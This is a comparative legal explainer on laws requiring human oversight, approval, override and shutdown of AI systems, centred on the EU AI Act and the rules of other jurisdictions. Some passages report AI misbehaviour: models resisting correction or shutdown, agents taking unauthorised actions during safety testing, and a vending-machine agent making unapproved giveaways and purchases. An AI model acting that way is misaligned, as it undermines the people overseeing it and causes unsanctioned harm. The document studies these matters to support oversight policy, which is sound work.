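# Human Control, Override and Shutdown of AI Systems: How Legal Requirements Differ Between Jurisdictions

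## What control, override and shutdown mean in law

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly require people to keep some control over AI systems. Depending on the law, someone must supervise a system while it runs, approve certain actions before it takes them, reconsider its decisions, or be able to switch it off. The European Union, China, South Korea, Vietnam and some US states have enacted such duties, while other governments, including Singapore's, recommend similar practices without requiring them. The terms are much the same everywhere, but "human oversight" can mean monitoring by a trained employee in one country and an appeal for the person affected in another.

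Such rules exist partly because AI decisions are hard to question afterwards. The European Commission notes in *AI Act*, its overview of the EU's general law on AI, that people often cannot find out why a system reached a decision, so it is hard to tell whether it treated a job applicant or a benefits claimant unfairly.

### Five powers over one system

An employer might use a program to score job applicants. Applicants answer questions in writing or aloud during an online assessment, the program gives each of them a score, and the employer invites the highest scorers to an interview. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples for the AI Act, classes this system as high-risk because the scores materially influence who gets the job. A law could give people at least five different powers over such a system.

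One is supervision, in which a recruiter watches the program, knows what it can and cannot do, and notices when something goes wrong, for instance when everyone who took the assessment on a phone starts to score badly. EU law treats this as the core of human oversight but defines the term more broadly. The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the amended article, under which the supervisor must also be able to set results aside and halt the system.

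A stricter law might require prior approval, where a person must consent before the system takes a particular action. The program could then rank applicants freely but could not send a rejection letter until a recruiter agreed. This power matters more as software does more by itself. In one of the Commission's employment examples, a tutoring platform's system suspends a tutor's account for a month once the tutor's performance score has stayed below 4 out of 5 for three consecutive weeks. Under a prior-approval rule, a person would have to approve the suspension first, and the platform would lose some of the speed it wanted from automation. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) calls this conflict between oversight and speed the "human oversight paradox".

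An override changes a single result. For example, a recruiter who disagrees with one score can move that applicant onto the shortlist while the program carries on with the rest. In human review, a person with the authority to change a decision reconsiders it, often because the applicant has asked. Both powers affect only the cases that somebody looks at. The Commission gives the example of a background-check tool that labels candidates "high risk". Human review is formally part of the process, but the employer may drop those candidates before a caseworker opens their files. The Commission still classes a candidate-ranking tool as high-risk when recruiters are free to override it, because the ranking remains the main input to their decision.

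Stopping the system is different again, and requires a stop capability, the technical means to interrupt a running program. The program must also end in a safe state so that stopping it does no harm. An unsafe stop by a surgical robot could physically injure a patient. If the applicant scorer halts halfway through a batch, the employer's records must not show the unscored applicants as rejected. Stopping the program doesn't help applicants it has already rejected, who need a review of their cases.

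Finally, a public authority may issue a halt order, a command to suspend, withdraw or shut down a system, service or model. EU law distinguishes between withdrawal, which keeps further copies off the market, and recall, which aims to get back or disable the copies that employers already have. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, refers to both as outcomes of proceedings by the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI. An operator that fails to carry out corrective action ordered by the Office risks a periodic penalty of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

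An employer can hold some of these powers and lack others. For example, it may be free to override every score but be unable to interrupt the program, because the program runs on the supplier's servers. A government can order a product off the market whether or not it has a stop button.

### Four questions for comparing rules

Rules from different countries can be compared by asking of each who holds the power, what it acts on, what triggers it, and whether it is binding.

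The holder is usually the system's provider or its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name; US statutes often call it the "developer". The deployer uses the system in its own work. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* gives the example of a company that develops a CV-screening tool and a bank that uses it. A bank that commissions such a tool and runs it under its own name takes on both roles. Under the AI Act, the provider must make human oversight possible, and the deployer must assign it to someone with the competence and authority to carry it out. Other holders are outside both firms. A rejected applicant, for example, may have a right to ask for review but no say over whether the program keeps running.

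Who can order an AI system halted depends on corporate structure. The European Union's amending regulation gives the AI Office exclusive supervision of a system when the same company or corporate group also developed its underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions for some sectors that already have their own supervisor. If an independent software firm builds an applicant-scoring system on another company's model, national authorities remain responsible for supervising it.

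The power can act on any of five things. The smallest is a single output, such as one applicant's score. Next come the running system in one employer's office, the service that the provider sells to many employers, and the product's availability on a country's market. The largest is the model, the trained software that the provider used to build the scorer and that other firms may have used to build translation tools, tutoring programs and customer-service agents. Shutting down the model stops all of these products at once, while stopping only the scorer leaves the model running for the others.

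Regulation now applies to AI models because a model's abilities carry over to every system that runs on it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists behaviour that resists correction or shutdown among the risks of recent models. It reports that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two leading developers each published accounts of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during testing. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

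The powers differ in what triggers them. Supervision needs no trigger because it applies for as long as the system is in use. Prior approval is triggered by the kind of action, review by a decision that has gone against someone, a stop by a malfunction or danger, and a halt order by an authority's finding that a product is unsafe or breaks the rules. Small differences in wording can greatly affect when a law applies. Colorado's new law applies when automated tools "materially influence" a consequential decision about a consumer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Employers and their lawyers will argue over how much influence is material, and the dispute has already begun. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce,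 objects that the state's draft rules presume material influence more readily than the statute allows.

### Risk categories

Most laws sort AI systems by risk and attach control duties only to some of them. The AI Act has four risk levels. It bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and imposes its heaviest duties, including human oversight, on high-risk systems. Certain other systems, including chatbots and tools for making deepfakes, carry disclosure duties. The many remaining systems carry no extra duties.

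An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including employment, education, credit and policing. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, and AI can count as high-risk if it is a product covered by those laws, such as medical software, or a safety component of one. The applicant scorer falls under Annex III, but much of the other software in the same personnel department is not subject to the high-risk duties. The European Commission exempts programs that schedule interviews, check whether an applicant belongs to the bar, or only file the contents of CVs in a searchable database. A system that profiles people is not exempt.

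Other jurisdictions use different terms for the systems they regulate. South Korea uses "high-impact" AI. Colorado's 2024 statute used "high-risk", but its replacement regulates "automated decision-making technology" instead. The definition in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* excludes calculators, spell-checkers and tools that an individual uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review. Colorado and the EU would therefore probably treat the CV-filing program the same way, though under different tests. According to Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite*, the Colorado law does cover tools employers use in decisions on hiring, promotion, pay and performance.

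Legislators classify frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, by the computing power that went into training them instead of by their use. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". According to Schwab and colleagues, California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold for a frontier model ten times higher, at 10^26.

### Statutes, regulations, standards and voluntary frameworks

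A statute is a law passed by a legislature. In the United States, a regulation is a set of detailed rules that an agency writes under a statute's authority. The EU uses the same word for a law that its Parliament and Council adopt and that applies directly in every member state, so the AI Act is called a regulation but functions as a statute. China's "measures" on AI are issued by ministries and regulators. They bind firms but rank below the national legislature's statutes.

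Colorado shows how these layers interact. Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May 2026, repealing the state's 2024 AI Act before it took effect. The new statute takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. On 6 October, the state's Department of Law published interim draft rules to implement the statute. Businesses had asked for more time, and the department answered in a cover letter that the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjusted. Crenshaw replied that such a statement does not bind future enforcement decisions, and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules or, failing that, staged dates. The Chamber lobbies for business and has an interest in delay, but it is right that a firm cannot rely on a cover letter as it can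 on a date in a rule.

Harmonised standards are European technical standards that nobody has to follow. Once the EU cites one in its Official Journal, however, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching legal duty, and the authority must then show that something is wrong. The standards for the high-risk duties are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that its staff updated in October 2026, records that the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines of April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest, which leaves providers without a finished harmonised standard on what adequate human oversight looks like.

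Voluntary frameworks carry no such legal benefit. Examples include Singapore's guidance on AI governance and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The Commission presents the Code as a practical way to comply with the Act, but according to the European Parliament note, it cannot create a presumption of compliance. Firms may still have good reasons to follow a voluntary framework, for instance if a customer contract requires it.

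### The EU timetable after the 2026 amendment

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2025. The high-risk duties were to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for products under Annex I.

The European Union's amending regulation of 8 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, six days before the original Annex III deadline. Its preamble attributes the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment procedures.

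In December 2026, the AI Act therefore does not yet require an employer to supervise the applicant scorer or its provider to build in a way to stop it. The high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market before its category's start date only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. A provider could sell the scorer to private employers in November 2027, make no significant design changes, and stay outside the high-risk duties indefinitely. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

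The Act does not apply to systems that firms or governments supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). This comparison covers only civil rules.

### Where each jurisdiction stands in December 2026

The United States has no general federal statute on AI. By June 2026, states were increasingly regulating it themselves, six months after President Trump had warned them not to (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026). That month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, though as a proposal it does not change anyone's legal duties (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

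Colorado's statute and California's regulations on automated decisions both take effect on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) finds that they have "vastly different thresholds" for coverage. California's rules apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy statute, so a firm may have duties in one state and none in the other for the same hiring tool.

| Jurisdiction | Main instruments | Position in December 2026 |
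|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act (2024), amended in 2026 | Partly applicable; high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) and 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| United States, federal | No general AI statute | Bill to override state laws is a proposal |
| California | Regulations on automated decisions; Senate Bill 53 on frontier models | Regulations apply from 1 January 2027; Senate Bill 53 in force |
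| Colorado | Senate Bill 26-189 | Enacted; applies from 1 January 2027; implementing rules still in draft in October 2026 |
| China | Rules on recommendation algorithms (2022), synthetic media (2023) and generative AI services (2023) | In force and binding; no general AI statute |
| South Korea | Framework act on AI; Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Both in force, the AI act since 22 January 2026 |
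| Vietnam | Law on Artificial Intelligence (2025) | In force since 1 March 2026, with transition periods for existing systems |
| United Kingdom | No general AI statute; data protection law covers automated decisions | Data protection law in force |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act (2025) | In force; no fines for firms |
| Singapore | Model AI governance frameworks, including one for AI agents | Voluntary |
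| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023 | Proposal; the Senate passed it in December 2024 |

The measures listed as "in force" in this table differ widely in legal effect. Japan's act imposes no fine on firms that ignore it, while an operator supervised by the AI Office can face penalties that increase daily. Schwab and colleagues found the same unevenness when they mapped provisions on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China. Only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models, and almost every public body responsible for evaluating models lacked the power to act on its findings.

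## Human supervision of a system while it runs

The European Union has the most detailed rules on supervising an AI system while it runs. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to ensure that high-risk systems allow the supervision it sets out, and Article 26 requires deployers to supply the supervisors. Neither duty applies before 2 December 2027.

### What the provider must design

Under Article 14(1), the provider must design the system, including its screens and controls, so that people can "effectively" oversee it for as long as it is in use. The Act does not define "effectively", and many disputes about the article will probably depend on what that word means. The provider of the applicant scorer might include a live chart of average scores by type of device, which would give a recruiter a chance of noticing that applicants on phones had started to score badly. A log file that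 only the provider's engineers understand would not give the recruiter that chance.

Article 14(2) requires human oversight to aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when the system is used as intended and when it is misused in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. If employers are likely to treat the score as an automatic cut-off, even though the instructions tell them to read the answers too, the provider has to plan for that. Oversight is meant especially to address risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity.

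Article 14(3) requires the measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the product where technically feasible, such as an alarm that sounds when scores shift suddenly. It can also, or instead, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as having a recruiter read the answers of every tenth rejected applicant. On a plain reading, a provider could rely entirely on instructions to deployers, as long as the result was still proportionate to the risk. However, Recital 73 of the Act, as reproduced by the German data-protection consultancy DATUREX, calls for built-in limits that the system itself cannot override, where appropriate. Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but create no duties of their own.

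### What the supervisor must be able to do

Article 14(4) lists what a system must enable its supervisors to do. Under point (a), they must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to detect malfunctions and unexpected behaviour. Under point (c), they must be able to interpret its output. For example, a recruiter who sees a score of 62 has to know whether it is a percentage of correct answers, a rank among applicants or a predicted chance of success in the job.

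Point (b), which is odder, requires that supervisors be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. A provider that warns a recruiter about the bias cannot ensure that the recruiter stays aware of it through an afternoon of scoring, and a recruiter who is aware of it may still give in to it.

Under point (d), the recruiter can decide not to use the scorer for a particular applicant, disregard a score, override it, or reverse it after it has taken effect. Reversal is likely to be the hardest to provide, because by then the applicant may have received a rejection and the job may have gone to someone else. Point (e) adds a way to stop the system safely.

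All five points apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". This could mean that some systems need less thorough versions of each ability, so that a tool for ranking warehouse trainees needs less explanation than one that advises judges on sentences. It could also mean that a provider may leave an ability out. The qualifier's position before the whole list favours the second reading, but a provider that left out the ability to override would struggle to show that people could still oversee the system effectively. The provider makes this judgement first and, for most Annex III uses, also assesses its own compliance, so an authority may review the judgement only after something has gone wrong.

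Article 14(5) sets a much more specific rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on a camera feed with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this two-person check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the check disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. The rest of Article 14 still applies, so human supervision is still required.

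### What the deployer must add

Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A junior recruiter who needs a manager's permission to set aside the system's score lacks the necessary authority.

Competence is harder to establish, because people who are good at a job may not be good at judging a machine that does it. For example, the economic researcher Johannes Walter told Andrews in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that judges have a great deal of judicial training, but there is little research on what would improve their handling of AI advice. Walter also warned against treating human oversight as a "panacea" that lets everyone else stop worrying about the system.

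According to the German engineering association VDE, Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, carry out the oversight measures, check that the input data suit the system's purpose, and suspend use if risks or malfunctions appear. The Act sets no limit on how many systems one person may supervise or how long a shift may last. TechDispatch (2025), a briefing on human oversight, recommends stable and fair working conditions and enough time for review. Time matters as much as formal authority, since a recruiter with ten seconds for each applicant can rarely do more than agree with the system.

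### The draft European standard

A harmonised standard should supply much of the detail missing from Article 14. The table of contents of the current draft, prEN 18229-3, shows how its drafters have approached these gaps. It appears in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, Germany's national standards body.

The draft ties supervision to risk scenarios and has a clause on the "reaction timeframe", presumably the time a person has to respond before harm occurs. Other clauses cover overloaded supervisors and systems in which it is not technically feasible for a person to intervene in real time. The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. For the applicant scorer, these could mean reading a sample of rejections every Friday, responding to an alarm, or watching the scores as they come in. The Friday review costs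 the least but comes too late for anyone the employer has already rejected that week.

Two parts of the draft appear to go further than the wording of the Act. One sets conditions, including limits on residual risk, on measures that the provider leaves to the deployer. These conditions could prevent providers from relying on a good manual. The other requires or recommends testing for automation bias as well as awareness of it. For biometric identification, the draft covers technical means of blocking unreviewed matches and ways of keeping the reviewers independent of each other, since the second reviewer may otherwise follow the first.

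The draft is aimed mainly at organisations that put AI systems on the market, according to StandICT.eu's summary of its scope, *AI trustworthiness framework*. The presumption of compliance also favours these organisations, because it applies to the system. An employer that buys a scoring system built to the standard would still have to show that its own recruiters were competent and had authority.

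The standard is also some way from being usable. In February 2026, the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* still listed human oversight as one part of a broader draft that also covered logging and transparency. DIN published a separate draft on human oversight on 7 August and opened it to comments in Germany until 7 October. Two weeks after that deadline, the European Parliament still described the standard as in development.

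When the standard is published depends on the result of the enquiry. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to speed up their AI standards by skipping the formal vote when an enquiry is positive and leaving the comments for the next version. If they do that here, a positive result could lead to quick publication with known objections unanswered. Publication would take longer after a negative result. ETUC reported that the quality-management draft failed its enquiry in January 2026 after drawing 1,288 comments. It was published nine months later. The same delay would push the oversight standard to July 2027, less than five months before the Annex III duties begin. The European Commission would then have to check the text against the Act before citing it in the Official Journal.

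Outsiders have trouble following this work. Drafts are confidential while the committees work on them, and DIN charges at least €105.20 for the version it put out for comment. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Until the harmonised standards arrive, providers can use non-binding guidance. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), issued a guideline on human oversight for this interim period. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have also drafted guidance, ISO/IEC 42105, which was in its final ballot in February 2026. Following ISO/IEC 42105 gives a firm no presumption of compliance in the EU unless Europe adopts and cites it. The Commission has already found that one international AI standard, on management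 systems, differs too much from the Act's requirements to be used for this purpose.

### South Korea, Vietnam and the texts without binding force

South Korea's rule is shorter and is already in force. Article 34 of its framework act on AI requires firms that provide high-impact AI to take measures that include human management and oversight, a risk-management plan, and plans for explaining results and protecting users. The implementing decree requires the firm to publish the name and contact details of the person in charge. Ministry guidelines add practical detail but are not binding. A firm that neglects the duty first receives an order to correct the problem, and can be fined up to 30 million won only if it disobeys.

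The Korean and European rules both require a human supervisor, but they differ in where that person works. The EU's Article 26(2) requires an employer that uses an applicant-scoring tool to assign a competent person. Korea's Article 34 applies mainly to the firm that offers the tool or a service built on it, and less clearly to an employer that only uses the tool for its own hiring. A supervisor at the provider may understand the system better but won't see the applicants. However, the Korean rule gives the public a named person to contact, which the EU's Article 14 doesn't.

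Vietnam's law puts more weight on design. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can supervise them and intervene, and deployers must preserve the ability to intervene while the systems are in use. The law also includes a general principle that people should keep control over AI systems' decisions and behaviour. It has much less detail than the AI Act on what the supervisor should know or be able to do, so decrees and technical standards will determine how demanding the duty is in practice.

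The Council of Europe's convention on AI binds the states that ratify it and puts no direct duty on firms. Under Article 8, those states must have "adequate" transparency and oversight requirements, suited to the context and risks. A state could meet this with a rule like Article 14 of the EU AI Act or with a much looser one.

Japan and Singapore address human supervision only in voluntary guidance. Japan's AI Guidelines for Business recommend that firms consider using human judgement at suitable points so that a system does not make unfair decisions on its own. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework provides a method for choosing how much human involvement a use needs, based on the likelihood and severity of harm. People may be "in the loop" and make the decision themselves, "over the loop" and able to take over, or "out of the loop" and not involved.

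| Instrument | Who must act | What it asks for | Kind of rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | A system that people can effectively supervise | Design feature | Enacted, not yet applicable |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(2) | Deployer | Competent, trained supervisors with authority and support | Staffing arrangement | Enacted, not yet applicable |
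| South Korea, Article 34 | Firm providing high-impact AI | Human management and oversight, with a named person | Staffing arrangement | In force |
| Vietnam, high-risk rules | Provider and deployer | A system that people can supervise, and the ability to intervene in use | Mainly a design feature | In force, with transition periods |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 8 | State | Adequate oversight requirements in national law | Principle | Binds only states that ratify |
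| Japan, business guidelines | Firms that choose to follow them | Human judgement at suitable points | Principle | Voluntary |
| Singapore, model framework | Firms that choose to follow it | Human involvement matched to likely harm | Principle, with a method | Voluntary |

### The clerk who signs everything

Singapore's terms are common in debates on AI, but they can make any human involvement look like supervision. Suppose the employer's hiring program drafts each rejection letter, and a clerk must sign it before it goes out. The clerk would appear to be supervising the program even if he signed every letter without reading it.

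Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that a person can be in the loop without being an overseer. They define someone as in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and on the loop if the process runs by default but they can prevent, change or override the result. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. They place human oversight in the second role, but the overseer must also be systematically prepared to monitor the process and able to intervene in a way that substantially reduces the risks.

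The letters can't go out without the clerk's signature. But the clerk doesn't monitor anything, and an automatic signature would produce the same letters. A colleague who never signs anything could be a better overseer by checking the pattern of scores every hour and halting the batch when phone users start to fail.

A gate has the advantage of holding decisions back when the supervisor is absent. If the clerk were off sick, a rule requiring a signature would hold back every letter, whereas a rule that sent letters automatically after a day unless the clerk objected would release them all. The two rules would have the same result if the clerk were at the desk but not reading the letters.

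The terms also fit the AI Act imperfectly. Article 14 is titled "Human oversight", but the two-person check in Article 14(5) is a gate, because no action may be taken without it. Article 14(4)(b) likewise refers to systems that only advise a person who then decides. Baum and Laux say they are not interpreting the Act's terms, and they accept that one person can be both gate and overseer. Their argument still shows that a signature is poor evidence that someone supervised the system.

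If the clerk worked under the AI Act, it would be less clear who was breaking the law. The provider could argue that its system allowed the clerk to understand, question and override every score, as Article 14(4) requires. The employer could argue that it had appointed a trained clerk with the authority to refuse. The case against the employer would be strongest if it had set a quota that left no time to read, because Article 26(2) also requires support. The case against the provider would rest on the requirement that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", which they might not be if, for instance, the screen showed only a name and a button marked "sign all". If neither was true and the clerk was simply careless, it might not be obvious that anyone had broken the Act.

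Baum and Laux also see a conflict when one person must both do the work with a system and watch for its failures. A recruiter who must get through 200 letters a day has a reason not to check the program closely. They propose adding independent people at other levels, some to examine patterns across many decisions and others to check legal compliance. Close familiarity with a system can also weaken oversight. In their example, a clinician has worked so long with an early-warning system in intensive care that its predictions shape the clinician's own sense of which patients are in danger. The clinician can still override the system but is no longer a fully independent check on it.

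### Blame without control

The legal scholar Melanie Fink objects that an overseer may absorb the blame for a system's failures without having real control over it. The recruiter did not choose the training data, cannot see how the program weighs an answer, and may have inherited a workload that makes careful checking impossible, but is still the one on record when a discriminatory pattern comes to light. Under Article 14(2), human oversight is meant to deal especially with the risks that remain after the provider's other measures, which strengthens Fink's objection. Andrews makes the related point that if the technology causes harm, it will matter how far the person followed the provider's instructions.

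The Act puts its duties on firms. Providers and deployers face its penalties, and a recruiter's lack of training or authority is evidence of the employer's breach. But the Act doesn't stop the employer from disciplining the recruiter or from telling a court that a human approved the decision.

Another reply is to give the overseer more control. Article 26(2) formally requires that overseers have authority and support, and the recommendations on working conditions and review time would give them more control in practice. The additional layers of oversight that Baum and Laux propose would also help. A front-line recruiter who looks at one applicant at a time can hardly detect a bias that appears only across thousands of cases, so responsibility for finding it should lie with whoever sees the combined results.

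These replies weaken the objection but do not fully answer it. They work only if someone can distinguish a supervisor who has real control from one who has only the title, and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 explains how to do that.

### Testing whether oversight works

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to test compliance. An auditor can use a checklist to establish whether the supervisor has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. Alternatively, researchers can watch supervisors at work for a set period and measure whether they detect faulty outputs, intervene when they should and override the appropriate outputs.

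Checklists are easy to adopt, and public bodies already use them. In May 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, issued the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. The weakness of checklists is that an employer can truthfully tick every box for a trained, well-informed employee who never reads the letters they are supposed to review.

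An empirical test would catch the clerk if it measured errors detected, but not if it measured overall accuracy. Suppose a tester gives a recruiter 400 scored applications and has planted errors in 20 of the scores. The recruiter corrects 15 of the errors but also changes 38 scores that were right, leaving 357 right and 43 wrong. The clerk changes nothing and ends up with 380 right, despite detecting none of the errors. Which measure is better depends on how serious the planted errors were, and the Act sets no pass mark for either.

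Langer and colleagues also warn that testing takes expertise in psychology and experimental methods that small firms rarely have, and that results from one workplace may not carry over to another. They add that nobody has settled how often to repeat a test after the software or the staff change. Some outcomes also have no agreed right answer, especially fairness, because its competing definitions cannot all be satisfied at once. They suggest starting with a checklist and moving to an experiment when the results are unclear. That would save money, but it would miss cases like the clerk's, where the checklist would look clear and so no experiment would follow. Planting a few known errors in routine work would be a cheap way to catch such cases.

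They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if the firm justifies it only after an audit begins. Records made at the time would make such late justification harder. A post on the Commission's Futurium forum, *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, raises the question of how organisations can prove that oversight took place. Royce Priem replied in June 2026 that some of the evidence exists only at the moment of decision, including what the person saw on the screen and whether they could still have intervened. If the system does not record those facts then, later paperwork cannot recover them. For the applicant scorer, this would mean logging how long each letter was open before the clerk signed it.

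## Human approval before an AI agent acts

AI agents leave fewer natural points for human approval than a process in which a clerk signs rejection letters one at a time. This is because an agent carries out a task over many steps, often within minutes, using software tools and accounts. Some of those steps, such as a payment to a stranger, are hard to reverse.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with an office vending machine that the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run in 2025. Claude chose the stock and set the prices. It found suppliers for drinks that employees wanted, but it also repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. Anthropic later tried again with improved models and better oversight tools, and the machine in its offices did much better. At the Wall Street Journal,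 however, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

A person who had to approve unusual purchases would have kept the agent from buying the fish. The metal cubes are a harder case, because each sale would have looked ordinary and the problem was visible only in the total.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act rests on tacit assumptions that AI systems have clear boundaries, carry fairly stable risks and affect the world through human users. The last assumption matters most for prior approval. When a chatbot drafts an email, somebody usually reads it before sending it, so a person approves the action without any law requiring it. An agent that sends the email itself skips that step unless a designer adds it back. *如何在AI智能体的部署中针对高风险动作设置审批节点* (朱 and 吕, 2026), an article by two lawyers at the Chinese firm Jincheng Tongda on approval points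 for agents' high-risk actions, describes the change as a move from reviewing content to controlling actions.

### Whether oversight and agents are compatible

Agents are an obvious case of the conflict between oversight and speed that Kyrychenko and colleagues call a paradox. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) examine the problem for agents in more detail, but they think it can be solved. Their example is an agent that manages a research group leader's correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines minor requests, handling dozens of items an hour.

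The case for incompatibility can be set out in five steps:

1. People use an agent because it acts without asking them each time.
2. Human oversight means reacting to what the agent does, either action by action or by looking at the overall pattern.
3. Reacting to every action removes the benefit, since the head of the group would be handling her own mail again.
4. Looking only at the pattern keeps the benefit but is too coarse, because some harms become visible only after they have built up.
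5. Oversight therefore either defeats the purpose of the agent or fails to control it.

Baum and colleagues argue that people can oversee an agent in advance as well as by reacting to what it does. The head of the group can give the agent rules, values and limits, and specify when it must refer a matter back to her. For instance, she might let it decline invitations from strangers but require it to pass on any message about unpublished results. Afterwards she reads the logs and corrects the rules for the next round.

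Prior approval can be limited to consequential actions, and the agent can carry on with whatever doesn't depend on them. This also weakens the step about checking every action, which treats all actions as equally important. While a reply to a journalist waits for approval, the agent can keep arranging meetings with students, though it can't set a time for the journalist's interview. How much an approval delays the agent's work therefore depends less on how long the person takes than on how much other work has to wait for the answer.

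Someone still has to decide which actions are consequential. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, uses two tests, severity and reversibility, according to beckiefang (2026) in *收不回來的動作，誰有權說不？*, part of a Taiwanese blog series for managers. Actions with minor or reversible effects can go ahead automatically, while those with serious or irreversible effects need approval. A customer-service agent may refund a purchase as store credit, which the shop can take back, but needs approval to pay money into an outside account. The tests can conflict. A short thank-you email could go ahead because it is minor, but would need approval because it is irreversible. A firm has to decide which test prevails, and if irreversibility always does, a manager will have to approve most of her outgoing email.

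Approving individual actions also does little to prevent harm that builds up over many actions. According to beckiefang, OWASP recommends capping the number of times an agent may use a tool, or the running total of some value, and stopping the agent, slowing it or calling in a person when it reaches the cap. A weekly limit on losses would probably have caught the problem with the metal cubes.

More basically, limits set in advance work only if people can state them. Baum and colleagues point out that a human assistant learns much of what an employer cares about through training and conversation, and can say whether they have understood. An AI agent offers no reliable equivalent, so its user has to spell out what she would normally leave unsaid. She may specify the wrong thing, or the agent may fail to follow a sound instruction. The claim of incompatibility is therefore too strong as a general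 rule, but it is plausible for tasks where nobody can say beforehand which steps will matter.

### China's guidelines and frameworks

China has gone further than most countries in writing policy specifically for agents. On 8 May 2026, three government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and the ministry of industry, issued guidelines on them, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The regulator's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) explains that the guidelines respond to risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control, which arise because agents have a great deal of autonomy and extensive permissions. It also cites a government target for 2027 of more than 70 per cent adoption of agents and new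 smart devices. A rule that made people approve every step would be hard to reconcile with that target.

*How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that under the guidelines, users should keep final decision-making authority over an agent's autonomous decisions. This principle is the closest the guidelines come to requiring prior approval, but on its own it does not specify timing. Final authority could mean that the agent waits for consent, or that it acts and the user can reverse the result. Either would work for a restaurant reservation, but if the action is irreversible, the user has final authority only if the agent waits for approval.

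The guidelines are also less strict than press coverage suggests. Reuters writes that they require developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. In the translation published by Sinocism, a newsletter on China, this wording comes from a passage that calls for better tools for building and running agents but does not name a firm that must have them or a penalty for lacking them. Binding rules may follow in healthcare, transport, media and public security, where the guidelines support mandatory standards. A hospital's agent could therefore face a binding approval rule well before an office assistant does.

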